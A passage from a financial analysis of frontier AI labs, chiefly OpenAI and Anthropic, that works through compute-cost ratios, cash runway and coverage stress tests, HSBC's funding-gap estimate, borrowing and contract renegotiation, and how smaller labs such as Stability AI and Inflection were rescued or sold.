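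The ratio is not a profit margin on sales. Its denominator covers all computing, including the training of future models, as Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes. The $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half was only about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Serving a customer is therefore very profitable, and research accounts for most of the compute bill. (Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing, quoted earlier, is larger than the $8.9 billion that the prospectus gives for all computing in those six months, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.)

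The ratio also leaves out staff, marketing and the cloud partners' share of sales. Because Anthropic counts partner sales in full, the partners' share raises the numerator without adding to the denominator. If 40% of sales go through partners who keep a fifth, they receive 8% of Anthropic's revenue, and subtracting their share would lower the third-quarter ratio from 1.72 to about 1.58. OpenAI would look worse than Anthropic on this measure even if their customers and costs were identical.

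A change in how Anthropic obtains computing capacity could also distort the ratio. The company used to buy mostly cloud services, which it recorded as an expense when the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, mainly from Broadcom. Accountants treat many such leases like purchases, splitting the cost into depreciation and interest. If Anthropic leaves the interest out of its compute expense, the ratio will rise without the company paying any less.

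Outsiders can't tell why the ratio moves, either. Anthropic's prospectus does not give the number of tokens (the small pieces of text by which it bills most usage) or its revenue and cost per token. It also omits the share of contracted computing that suppliers have delivered and the share that customers are using. A fall in the ratio could come from lower prices, idle chips or more expensive chips. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter fall on expensive short-term computing. If so, the fall would be less worrying than one caused by a price war, because Anthropic could replace that computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require these figures, as it already requires oil and gas producers to report their output, average prices and production costs.

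### When growth reduces the burn

Revenue growth reduces a lab's burn only if revenue grows by more than spending does. Birch, which keeps 60 cents of each new dollar of revenue, would need an extra $5 billion a year in revenue to cover another $3 billion a year of research computing.

The two labs' latest quarters differ considerably on this test. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter and its compute costs by $4.3 billion, which left about 20 cents of each new dollar for everything else, down from 68 cents in the second quarter. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) that the third quarter was the first to add less revenue than the one before. The October prospectus had made this hard to see, because it gave the quarter's revenue only as 86 times that of late 2024.

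OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion in the third quarter, but its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each new dollar of revenue. Faster growth at that ratio would have increased its losses.

OpenAI's forecasts assume that this will change. It recorded $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025 and expects about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast looks safe. OpenAI recorded about $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and three months at the current run-rate would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion.

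The 2027 forecast is much harder to reach, and the two flat months have made it harder still. With a run-rate of $70 billion in December, OpenAI could have reached the forecast $105 billion of revenue by growing about 6% a month. From $50 billion, it needs to grow about 11% a month all year, which would take the run-rate to around $175 billion by the end of 2027. It grew about 14% a month in the third quarter but less than 6% a month in the second. Even if it meets the forecast, it will collect less cash than it records as revenue. If customers paid one month late on average, it would collect about $95 billion in 2027, some $10 billion less than its revenue.

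The forecast leaves little room for such a shortfall. OpenAI expects revenue to rise by $70 billion in 2027 but cash burn to fall by only $5 billion, from $45 billion to $40 billion. If receipts rose as much as revenue, total payments would rise by $65 billion, from about $80 billion to $145 billion. If OpenAI spent that much but collected only $95 billion, it would burn $50 billion, more than in 2026, even though revenue had nearly tripled.

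## Calculating runway and testing it against bad years

OpenAI would burn about $50 billion in 2027 if it met its revenue forecast but its customers paid a month late. Whether it could afford that depends on its cash at the start of the year. A runway calculation combines a lab's cash, burn, contracts and receipts, and an analyst can change one at a time to see how the lab would cope in a bad year.

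### From a single division to a running balance

Dividing cash on hand by cash burn works only while the burn stays the same, and no frontier lab's burn does. The alternative, a running balance, can be written as a formula:

cash at the end = cash at the start + receipts from customers + funding received − operating payments − obligations due

Obligations due are payments under signed contracts, mostly for computing. Operating payments are all other payments, such as salaries, marketing and computing rented at short notice, so no payment is counted twice. Funding counts in the period when the money arrives. The runway ends in the first period when the cash balance would fall below zero.

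The periods should be short. Suppose Birch starts the year with $2.5 billion, collects $10 billion from customers, pays out $16 billion and receives a $12 billion investment in September. Its year-end balance would be $8.5 billion, but it would have run out of money in June.

The coverage ratio is a quicker check on the coming year:

coverage ratio = (cash on hand + receipts expected in the next 12 months) ÷ obligations due in the next 12 months

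A lab with a ratio below 1 can't pay even its contracted bills without new money. A lab with a ratio above 1 may still run out of money, because it also has to pay its staff. If all of Birch's computing is under contract, its obligations are $12 billion and its ratio is 1.04, although it has only five months of cash. Dividing by all $16 billion of its payments gives 0.78, which is a better warning. I will call this version full coverage.

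### OpenAI's cash at the start of 2027

OpenAI's latest reported balance is more than $100 billion at the end of September 2026. Its forecast for the year implies that it will burn roughly $14 billion to $19 billion in the fourth quarter, which would leave between $81 billion and $86 billion at the end of December if no new money came in.

Some new funding has probably come in. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the first part of the autumn funding round in early November. If all $11 billion arrives by the end of the year, OpenAI will start 2027 with $92 billion to $97 billion. If investors also pay the rest of the $20 billion it is seeking, the balance could reach $106 billion. An opening balance of $90 billion is a reasonable middle estimate.

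OpenAI may still have money to come from its previous round, and the $90 billion estimate leaves this money out. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to 信報財經新聞's *OpenAI融資目標據報削100億美元*, which cites the Financial Times. If its September balance was close to $100 billion, it had received at most about $92 billion from investors and lenders since January, so at least $30 billion of the March round would have been unpaid or paid in something other than cash. But the September balance may have been well above $100 billion.

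### OpenAI in a good year and three bad ones

Dina relays forecasts for 2027 of $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion in burn. If receipts equal revenue, these imply payments of about $145 billion. The table keeps those payments fixed, adds no new funding and lowers the revenue.

| 2027 revenue | Cash burn | Runway from $80bn | Runway from $90bn | Runway from $105bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105bn (forecast) | $40bn | 24 months | 27 months | 32 months |
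| $84bn (20% below forecast) | $61bn | 16 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| $75bn | $70bn | 14 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| $50bn (no growth) | $95bn | 10 months | 11 months | 13 months |

All of the bad years are plausible. OpenAI's annualized revenue was recently about 20% below its internal target, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI is reportedly struggling to raise $20 billion as revenue falls short* (2026). The last row assumes only that sales stay flat, as they were in October and November. OpenAI would then run out of cash in December 2027, and its full coverage would be 0.97, compared with 1.34 if it met the forecast.

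OpenAI's ordinary coverage ratio is unknown because the company has not published what it owes under contract in 2027. It has had few other fixed bills. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on equipment and buildings. Nearly all of its first-quarter burn therefore came from running the business.

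The table makes two simplifications that affect the results.

The runway calculation assumes that customers pay immediately. OpenAI's burn forecast may already allow for customers paying a month late. If it does, OpenAI's own planned payments are about $135 billion, and its runway with no growth is nearly 13 months. If it doesn't, the runway in the forecast case falls from 27 months to 22.

Payments would also fall a little if sales fell short, because serving fewer customers takes less computing. If OpenAI saved 20 cents for each dollar of missing revenue, its cash would last 13 months in the no-growth case instead of 11. It might save less if much of its capacity is take-or-pay. Cuts to research and staff could save much more, but a stress test should leave them out at first because they are a management decision.

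### The same cases quarter by quarter

The table also assumes that revenue arrives evenly through the year, which is wrong for a growing company. Collecting $105 billion in 2027 would take the growth of about 11% a month calculated earlier, and collecting $75 billion about 6% a month. With payments of about $36 billion every quarter, its balance would develop like this:

| Cash at the end of | Revenue of $105bn | Revenue of $75bn | Revenue of $50bn |
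|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $90bn | $90bn | $90bn |
| March 2027 | $69bn | $68bn | $66bn |
| June 2027 | $54bn | $48bn | $43bn |
| September 2027 | $47bn | $32bn | $19bn |
| December 2027 | $50bn | $20bn | −$5bn |

In March, the cash balances in the three cases are only $3 billion apart, so outsiders could barely tell from OpenAI's cash which case it was in. Monthly sales would be a much better guide. By June, the company would have less than six months of cash left in the no-growth case, and it would need to have started raising money well before then.

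In the forecast case, the balance stops falling in the autumn. By December 2027, OpenAI's sales would be running at about $175 billion a year against payments of $145 billion. If payments never rose again, it would not run out of money, and the 27-month runway estimate would be far too pessimistic.

But payments will almost certainly rise. OpenAI's projections imply a burn of about $64 billion a year for 2028 to 2030. At that rate, the $50 billion left at the end of 2027 would last until about October 2028, a runway of 21 months.

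The $75 billion case depends even more on 2028. If revenue kept growing 6% a month and payments stayed level, OpenAI's cash would fall to about $10 billion in mid-2028 and then recover. If payments instead rose by a quarter in January 2028, the cash would run out in April. That increase would be modest compared with the one OpenAI plans for 2027, which is about 80%.

### Why a single runway figure is misleading

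Burn is the difference between two much larger amounts, so a small error in either one produces a big error in the runway. The next table starts from OpenAI's forecast case and makes each estimate 10% worse in turn.

| Change | Cash burn | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40bn | 27 months |
| Opening cash 10% lower | $40bn | 24 months |
| Revenue 10% lower | $51bn | 21 months |
| Payments 10% higher | $55bn | 20 months |
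| Revenue 10% lower and payments 10% higher | $65bn | 17 months |
| Revenue 10% higher and payments 10% lower | $15bn | 72 months |

A 10% error in payments changes the runway estimate by seven months, more than twice as much as a 10% error in cash. Yet outsiders know least about payments. News coverage tends to focus on the cash balance and revenue because those figures leak.

If the revenue and payment figures could each be off by 10%, the runway is somewhere between 17 months and six years. Assuming an error of only 10% is generous, since OpenAI's burn forecast for 2026 was off by 80%. A runway of "27 months" is therefore more precise than the evidence supports. It is more accurate to say that without new money, OpenAI has about a year if its sales stay flat and roughly two years if it meets its forecast.

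### Anthropic's next 12 months

Anthropic had about $250 billion after its November listing, before fees. Williams (2026) noted in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that even in June, before the listing, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with larger reserves.

Nolan puts Anthropic's September liquidity higher, at $146.6 billion, but that figure includes an available credit line that must be worth about $15 billion. A stress test should exclude the credit line.

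Against this cash, Anthropic has $70.7 billion of contracted bills due in the 12 months from October 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported about $70 billion, based on a version of the prospectus filed eight days earlier. Total commitments rose by $5.5 billion between the two versions, so most of the increase must fall due in later years.

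Cash alone covers the $70.7 billion about 3.5 times. If revenue stays at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion, cash and revenue together cover it 4.5 times. Anthropic must also pay for staff, marketing and its cloud partners' share of sales. Subtracting computing costs and adjusted profit from third-quarter revenue leaves about $4.6 billion for these, or $18 billion a year. Including these costs, full coverage is 3.6, compared with 1.34 for OpenAI in its forecast case.

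### Anthropic through 2030

The bill rises steeply after September 2027, to an average of about $117 billion a year. The table shows what happens if Anthropic raises no more money and its revenue stops growing.

| 12 months from | Cash at start | Receipts | Obligations due | Other payments | Cash at end | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | $250bn | $68bn | $71bn | $18bn | $229bn | 4.5 |
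| October 2027 | $229bn | $68bn | $117bn | $18bn | $162bn | 2.5 |
| October 2028 | $162bn | $68bn | $117bn | $18bn | $95bn | 2.0 |
| October 2029 | $95bn | $68bn | $117bn | $18bn | $28bn | 1.4 |

Anthropic would use another $17 billion in the last quarter of 2030, leaving about $11 billion. So it could pay every contract it has signed through 2030 without any growth, but it would use nearly all its cash.

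This is a much lower bar than the $200 billion of annual revenue mentioned earlier, because Anthropic can pay its bills with less while its cash lasts. Williams also writes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending. Whether it does so determines if the contracts were a good investment, but a company can go years without recouping its spending and still make every payment.

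The no-growth case is still bleak. Anthropic would have almost no reserve at the end of 2030 and would still owe about $450 billion over the following 15 years. It would also have bought no computing under its agreements that set no fixed amount, though it would probably need that computing to keep up with its competitors.

The next table shows the steady rate of revenue growth that Anthropic would need from October 2026 under different conditions, assuming other payments stay at 27% of revenue, as in the third quarter. The last row adds $165 billion for the agreements without a fixed amount, all due by the end of 2030, which is probably too harsh an assumption.

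| Bills Anthropic must pay by the end of 2030 | Cash left at the end | Revenue growth needed per year | Annual revenue rate at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | None | −2% | $62bn |
| Signed contracts | $50bn | 8% to 9% | $96bn |
| Signed contracts | $250bn, as now | 38% | $268bn |
| Signed contracts and $165bn more | $50bn | 34% | $235bn |

Growth of 34% a year for four years is a substantial requirement, even though Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in a single quarter in the summer of 2026. Williams says demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be close to saturation. EconoTimes notes that, according to the prospectus, the company's ability to meet its commitments depends on growth in customers and revenue.

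Revenue can also fall even if a lab keeps all its customers. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue, off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, though higher usage more than made up for it. If prices kept falling at that rate and usage stopped growing, revenue would drop by about 19% in a year.

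A harsher test halves Anthropic's revenue to $34 billion a year and leaves its other payments at $18 billion, because staff costs don't fall automatically with revenue. The company would then burn about $55 billion in the first year and just over $100 billion a year after that. Its cash would last about 35 months, until late summer 2029. Without the money from its listing, it would last 21 months, until mid-2028.

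Anthropic would last longer with half its present revenue than OpenAI would with more than double its sales. The comparison favors Anthropic, because its payments include only signed contracts and current running costs, while OpenAI's include everything it plans to spend in 2027. Anthropic would lose part of its advantage if it kept buying computing at its 2026 pace. But the $160 billion difference in opening cash is real and explains most of the result.

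The estimates that matter most for Anthropic are also different. They are how fast its revenue will grow after 2027, how much more computing it will commit to buy, and how much of its existing commitments it could cancel. A $10 billion error in the estimate of its cash changes little, and so does a single bad quarter.

### How HSBC estimated OpenAI's funding gap

Analysts can also present the same calculation as a funding gap, which is the amount of new money a lab needs to reach a chosen date. The best-known example is HSBC's November 2025 estimate that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030.

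In the model described in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025), HSBC estimated OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs at $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030, including $620 billion of data-centre rent. It expected revenue to grow to more than $213 billion in 2030, with 44% of the world's adults using OpenAI's products, and concluded that the company would still be unprofitable.

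ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* lists most of the steps between those inputs and the gap. It includes money from Nvidia but doesn't give the amount, so the $17.5 billion in the table is the figure needed to arrive at the gap. The second column repeats the calculation with figures from 2026, starting from OpenAI's July projection of its cash burn.

| | HSBC, November 2025 | With 2026 figures |
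|---|---|---|
| Cash outflow to 2030 | $282bn | $278bn |
| Reserve to keep at the end | +$10bn | +$10bn |
| Cash already available | −$17.5bn | −$40bn (end of 2025) |
| Undrawn debt | −$24bn | not counted |
| Sale of shares in the chipmaker AMD | −$26bn | not counted |
| New investment | −$17.5bn (Nvidia, inferred) | −$133bn (March round and $11bn of the autumn round) |
| Funding gap | $207bn | $115bn |

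HSBC's method is sound, but it includes money that could be unavailable in a bad year. AMD's shares would probably fall if demand for AI weakened, and lenders might refuse to provide the undrawn debt. Without those two items, HSBC would have calculated a gap of $257 billion.

The updated gap is smaller mainly because OpenAI raised so much in March 2026. It is also optimistic. If the July projection was already $20 billion out of date, the gap rises to $135 billion. If $30 billion of the March round also never arrives as cash, the gap rises to about $165 billion.

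The two outflow figures are almost identical, but they rest on different assumptions, so the match doesn't corroborate either one. OpenAI projects $350 billion of revenue in 2030, according to Stan, which is $137 billion more than HSBC projected. Its computing and infrastructure bill over the whole period is only $64 billion higher than HSBC's estimate. To end up with nearly the same burn, OpenAI must either expect most of the extra revenue to arrive late or plan to spend far more on other things than HSBC assumed. If revenue grew only as fast as HSBC predicted and OpenAI kept to its spending plans, the gap would be much larger than either column shows.

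HSBC tested its revenue assumption by changing the share of users who pay. Lichtenberg reports that raising the share from 10% to 20% would add $194 billion of revenue, nearly as much as the gap. OpenAI would have to spend some of that money serving the new subscribers, so the gap would shrink by less than $194 billion.

The analysts were less sure how far OpenAI could adjust its commitments, and called this flexibility "one unknown parameter" in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*. It matters a lot because the gap is small relative to the computing bill. On the 2026 figures, OpenAI could close a gap of $115 billion by avoiding about 13% of the $856 billion it plans to spend by 2030. If its contracts allowed no reductions, it would have to find the whole $115 billion from investors, lenders or customers.

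## Judging whether a lab can raise more, spend less or renegotiate

The runway tables assume that a lab keeps spending as planned until its account is empty. In practice, its managers would act long before that. They could sell more shares, borrow, cut research or ask suppliers for easier terms. An analyst has to judge how far each step would extend the runway, and whether it would still work under the conditions that made it necessary.

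### The case for watching growth first

Many investors would say that a lab's growth matters more than its cash balance. According to Huxiu, OpenAI has paid for its expansion through a cycle in which better models bring in more revenue, more revenue supports a higher valuation, and the higher valuation lets the company raise more money for the next model. On this view, a lab that keeps growing can always raise another round. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could cover the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027 by selling about 3% of the company.

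Events supported this argument until the autumn of 2026. Landymore notes that OpenAI had little trouble raising more money than it aimed for after it released ChatGPT.

Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI found that lenders supplied nearly that amount, much of it before revenue rose sharply in 2026, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing.

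The terms of those loans weaken the argument somewhat. Broadcom supported $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for Anthropic's chips. The largest supported portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are last in line for repayment. So lenders who relied on Anthropic and the chips alone committed only 13% of the money. The loans also pay only for equipment that lenders can seize, not for salaries or operating losses.

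### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI's attempt to raise money in autumn 2026 is the best recent test, because its revenue was growing quickly while it burned a lot of cash.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI raises $122bn at a valuation of $852bn |
| September | It seeks at least $30bn at about $1.4tn |
| By early November | It cuts the target to $20bn and the valuation to $1.25tn |
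| 6 November | About $11bn has reached its account |
| Early December | The round is still open, and investors have more time to join |

OpenAI received the first $11 billion of its funding round from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI was also working with banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and small investors, but one adviser to wealthy clients told the Financial Times that none of those clients wanted to take part.

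The growth argument is still partly right. Investors put $11 billion into a company that was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, at a valuation 47% higher than in March. Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in the same month, even though AI shares were falling. Its annualized revenue had risen by $10 billion in October, while OpenAI's had stayed flat.

But revenue growth of nearly 50% in its latest quarter wasn't enough to keep OpenAI from cutting its target. Investors complained to the Financial Times about how fast the company was burning cash and how little they could see of its finances. Some reduced the amounts they had planned to invest, 金融界 reports. It probably didn't help that in September OpenAI gave investors a run-rate of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before, according to Landymore.

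Anthropic was growing faster, had positive cash flow and had published its accounts, so the comparison with it can't show which of these problems mattered most.

A lab's cash determines how long it can wait for a better offer, even though growth also affects how much investors will pay. OpenAI's reserves didn't persuade investors to fill its round, but with more than $100 billion in September, the company could leave the round open. The missing $9 billion is less than three months of the burn that OpenAI forecasts for 2027. A lab with the same spending and $10 billion in cash would have run out of money before the end of the year, so it would have had to accept almost any price.

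The date by which a lab must start raising money is therefore more useful to an analyst than the later date when its cash runs out. OpenAI began its round in September and hadn't finished it by early December. If a round in a bad market takes six months, a lab with 11 months of runway has to start within five months.

OpenAI plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027 and has already postponed once. In the no-growth case worked out earlier, it would have about $43 billion in June and $19 billion in September. It could probably survive one more delay of a few months, but probably not a second.

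A lower listing price would hurt OpenAI less than a delayed listing. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion, according to Dina. Raising $50 billion would mean selling 4% of the company at that valuation and 5.6% at $900 billion. Existing shareholders would dislike the extra dilution, but it wouldn't threaten the company's ability to pay its bills. The greater danger is that nobody will buy new shares at any price the owners would accept.

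### Borrowing without a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many insurers and pension funds buy mainly investment-grade bonds, meaning those rated BBB− or higher. Dina reports that OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. OpenAI still plans to use the debt markets.

Oracle's borrowing costs give a rough idea of what OpenAI would pay for debt. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB− in July, and on 4 December Oracle's bonds due in 2036 yielded a record 8.91%, according to now財經's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*. OpenAI would probably pay more, because it is unrated and forecast to burn $45 billion in 2027. At 11%, a $20 billion loan would cost it $2.2 billion a year, about 5% of that burn.

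OpenAI could afford that interest. Repaying the $20 billion would be harder, because it might fall due around 2030, when the company's computing bills will be near their highest. Lenders also tend to set conditions, such as a minimum cash balance, and can demand the whole loan back if the borrower breaks them. Debt therefore lengthens the runway when the money arrives but, unlike new shares, can shorten it later.

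### How much a lab could cut

By Kahn's account of the prospectus, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. On paper, a lab in trouble could save four-fifths of that combined spending by stopping research and development, without cutting off any customers.

The true saving is smaller. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the half-year was $8.9 billion, so about $3.2 billion of the research figure is probably researchers' pay and related costs, which a lab can cut only by losing researchers.

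Contracts limit the saving further. Anthropic's computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If serving customers still took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, it accounted for around $2.5 billion and research for the other $7.4 billion. Rijo reports that about $5.0 billion of the computing was short-term capacity, which Anthropic could stop renewing. The remaining $4.9 billion would have been enough to serve every customer and keep about a third of the research computing. Not renewing would have saved roughly $20 billion a year once the short-term agreements had ended.

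Anthropic is losing some of that freedom as its longer contracts begin. The $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026 averages $17.7 billion a quarter, about seven times what it cost to serve customers in the third quarter. Anthropic would owe nearly all of it even if it stopped all research.

The imaginary lab Birch has $2.5 billion in cash and burns $6 billion a year. If it stops all its research computing, which costs $8 billion a year, the savings depend heavily on its contracts. The table compares a case where Birch can cancel all of this computing with one where $6 billion of it is under take-or-pay contracts. The last column assumes that customers start leaving for better models, so that sales and the cost of serving customers both fall 10% a month.

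| | Runway if sales hold steady | Runway if sales fall 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Birch can cancel all its research computing | No limit | 20 months |
| $6bn of research computing is take-or-pay | 7 months | 5 months |

Before any cuts, Birch had five months of runway. Giving up research does not extend it, because most of Birch's computing is under contract and its customers are leaving.

The assumption that customers leave is reasonable, though nobody knows how fast. OpenAI's experience offers some evidence. On 30 November it said that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September for safety research, and that this had hurt it competitively. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored no better as a coding agent than the model of two months earlier. Google had also brought out a new model at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's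 revenue was flat over the same two months. Several things changed at once, so the pause doesn't fully explain the flat revenue. But OpenAI was still spending heavily on research throughout, and a lab that had stopped research entirely would presumably do worse.

A lab can also cut too much capacity and lose sales. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a lab without enough computing capacity can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity elsewhere.

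A lab with customers waiting would do better to use its research chips to serve them. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, $1 billion of computing supports more than $6 billion of revenue. The lab could close a cash gap quite quickly this way, but it would have less computing for its next model. This option isn't open to a lab whose trouble began with customers leaving.

### Getting out of contracts

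The other large saving would come from renegotiating or leaving computing contracts. The clearest documented exits from such deals in 2026 were by Microsoft, which was not in financial difficulty.

Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports that Microsoft declined to renew a contract for Oracle's computing and then switched the capacity off. Securities Times's *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026) attributes this to Oracle's older Nvidia chips. It also reports that Microsoft withdrew from a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia and cancelled a deal of about $3 billion with Nscale in Britain, after grid connection delays pushed the site's expected power supply into the 2030s. Microsoft also decided against a large expansion in Texas but is still honouring its existing contracts there.

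In these cases a contract expired, a letter had never been binding, or the supplier couldn't deliver. There is no public sign that a supplier accepted less money under a firm contract it could fulfil. Labs may have won such concessions privately, but an analyst has little reason to assume so.

AIStockWire found that no public document gives cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. The remaining $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras, is partly cancellable. A cautious forecast would treat the $688 billion as binding until a prospectus or a supplier's filing shows otherwise.

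A lab that can't cancel a compute contract may be able to sublet the capacity. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, rents computing to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $15 billion a year. SpaceX had its own capacity to offer, though, while a lab that rents from a cloud provider may need the provider's permission to sublet.

The sublet price would depend on how scarce computing is at the time. Birch could cover the whole bill for its $6 billion a year of take-or-pay computing if it sublet at full price, but it would still lose $2.4 billion a year if rents had fallen by 40%. A general fall in demand for AI would leave labs with too much capacity and push rents down at the same time.

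### What suppliers would do to keep a customer

A large customer's failure would also hurt its suppliers, so they have a reason to compromise. How much they would concede depends on what else they could do with the chips. Suppose Birch owes a provider $6 billion a year. If the provider could rent the chips to others for $5.4 billion, it has no reason to accept less. If it could get only $2 billion, it is better off accepting $3 billion from Birch than letting Birch fail.

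Suppliers should therefore be most willing to cut prices when computing is plentiful. When it is scarce, they would rather take the capacity back and rent it to someone else, which would free the lab from the bill but leave it without the computing. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* reports that Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, sees limited near-term contract risk for the big cloud companies. He thinks firms that do little except rent out computing would be more exposed if shortages ease, because their financing is expensive and they need continued demand.

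Oracle has more at stake in OpenAI's survival than any other supplier. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, calculates that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue depends on OpenAI, which is consistent with their roughly $300 billion contract. Dubitsky is a harsh critic of Oracle and thinks its debt deserves a much lower rating, but the market has also come to see that debt as riskier. Five-year insurance against an Oracle default cost under 0.6% of the insured debt per year in late 2025 and around 3% by mid-November 2026. It reached a record 3.85% on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, reported in October that investors had also been buying this kind of insurance on CoreWeave.

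Oracle says it has all the money it needs to build what OpenAI ordered. That statement, quoted in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026), is about Oracle's ability to deliver, not OpenAI's ability to pay. Oracle expects positive free cash flow only from the second half of its 2028 financial year. Until then it is burning cash and servicing its own debt, so although it has the strongest motive to help OpenAI, it has one of the weakest balance sheets and can hardly afford to charge its biggest customer much less.

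Nvidia has more money, but its support has tended to shrink between the announcement and the contract. Its $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI became a $30 billion purchase of shares (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). Its guarantee for an OpenAI data centre campus in Ohio fell from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, 2026). The guarantee was finally capped at $105 billion, and in return Nvidia became the site's only chip supplier (Hess, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*, 2026).

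Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio data centres would not pay OpenAI's bills, because it covers the value of the buildings and excludes the rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). The guarantee helps OpenAI get the lease, but if OpenAI ran out of cash, it would protect the buildings' owners.

Broadcom's support for Anthropic's chips works similarly. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines, and would then make up part of the lenders' losses. Anthropic would lose the chips. Analysts should check who receives the money from a "backstop", because it is rarely the lab.

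Supplier support may also be weaker in a bad year. On 25 November, S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade, Huxiu reports. In August, Nvidia and six Wall Street firms launched a $500 billion plan to finance AI infrastructure, but it had not invested anything by 19 November.

### Labs that ran short

The smaller AI developers that got into difficulty in recent years mostly found a rescuer or a buyer.

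Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, came closest to failing. In early 2024 it was taking in less than $5 million a quarter and losing more than $30 million, and it couldn't pay the close to $100 million it owed to cloud providers and others. That June, The Information reported that investors had put in about $80 million. As part of the deal, suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from about $300 million of computing bills due in later years. The company also got a new chief executive, and it survived as a much less ambitious business.

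Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023, partly in computing rather than cash. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Investors reportedly got back a little more than they had put in. Inflection was not publicly known to have run out of money, and it stopped competing with the frontier labs before it needed another large round.

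xAI, Elon Musk's lab, used nearly $8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, and SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought it the following month in exchange for shares, at a reported value of $250 billion. xAI was not about to miss a payment either, but it was burning cash much faster than its revenue could replace, and the sale gave it a parent with other sources of income.

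Some struggling AI companies are not rescued. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. It reportedly owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million. Microsoft, also an investor, did not save it. Builder.ai didn't train leading models and was accused of inflating its sales, so it had less to attract a buyer. Other small developers have probably closed unnoticed, so known cases make rescue look more common than it is.

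So far, labs with respected researchers have been more likely to be rescued or sold than to go bankrupt. A rescue or sale would be harder to arrange for OpenAI or Anthropic because the sums are much larger. Stability's suppliers gave up about $400 million, while OpenAI's signed contracts are worth more than 1,800 times as much. Microsoft's payment to Inflection would cover about five days of OpenAI's 2026 cash burn.

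A buyer could pay in shares, as SpaceX did, instead of finding hundreds of billions in cash. It would still have to fund the burn, which OpenAI forecasts at $40 billion in 2027 and about $64 billion a year after that. The few companies that could do so are mostly OpenAI's suppliers or rivals. Britain's competition authority investigated even the Inflection deal before clearing it, so a takeover of OpenAI by Microsoft, Google or Amazon would face much closer scrutiny. Governments may not step in either. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal backstop for AI infrastructure in November 2025 but soon retreated from it, and Altman said the company didn't want government guarantees for its data centres.

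Stability's rescue is therefore a better guide than Inflection's sale to a crisis at one of the largest labs. Investors would put in new money at a much lower valuation, and suppliers would accept later payments, smaller contracts or shares. The landlords and chip owners who borrowed to build would be the hardest to persuade, because they need the rent to repay their lenders.

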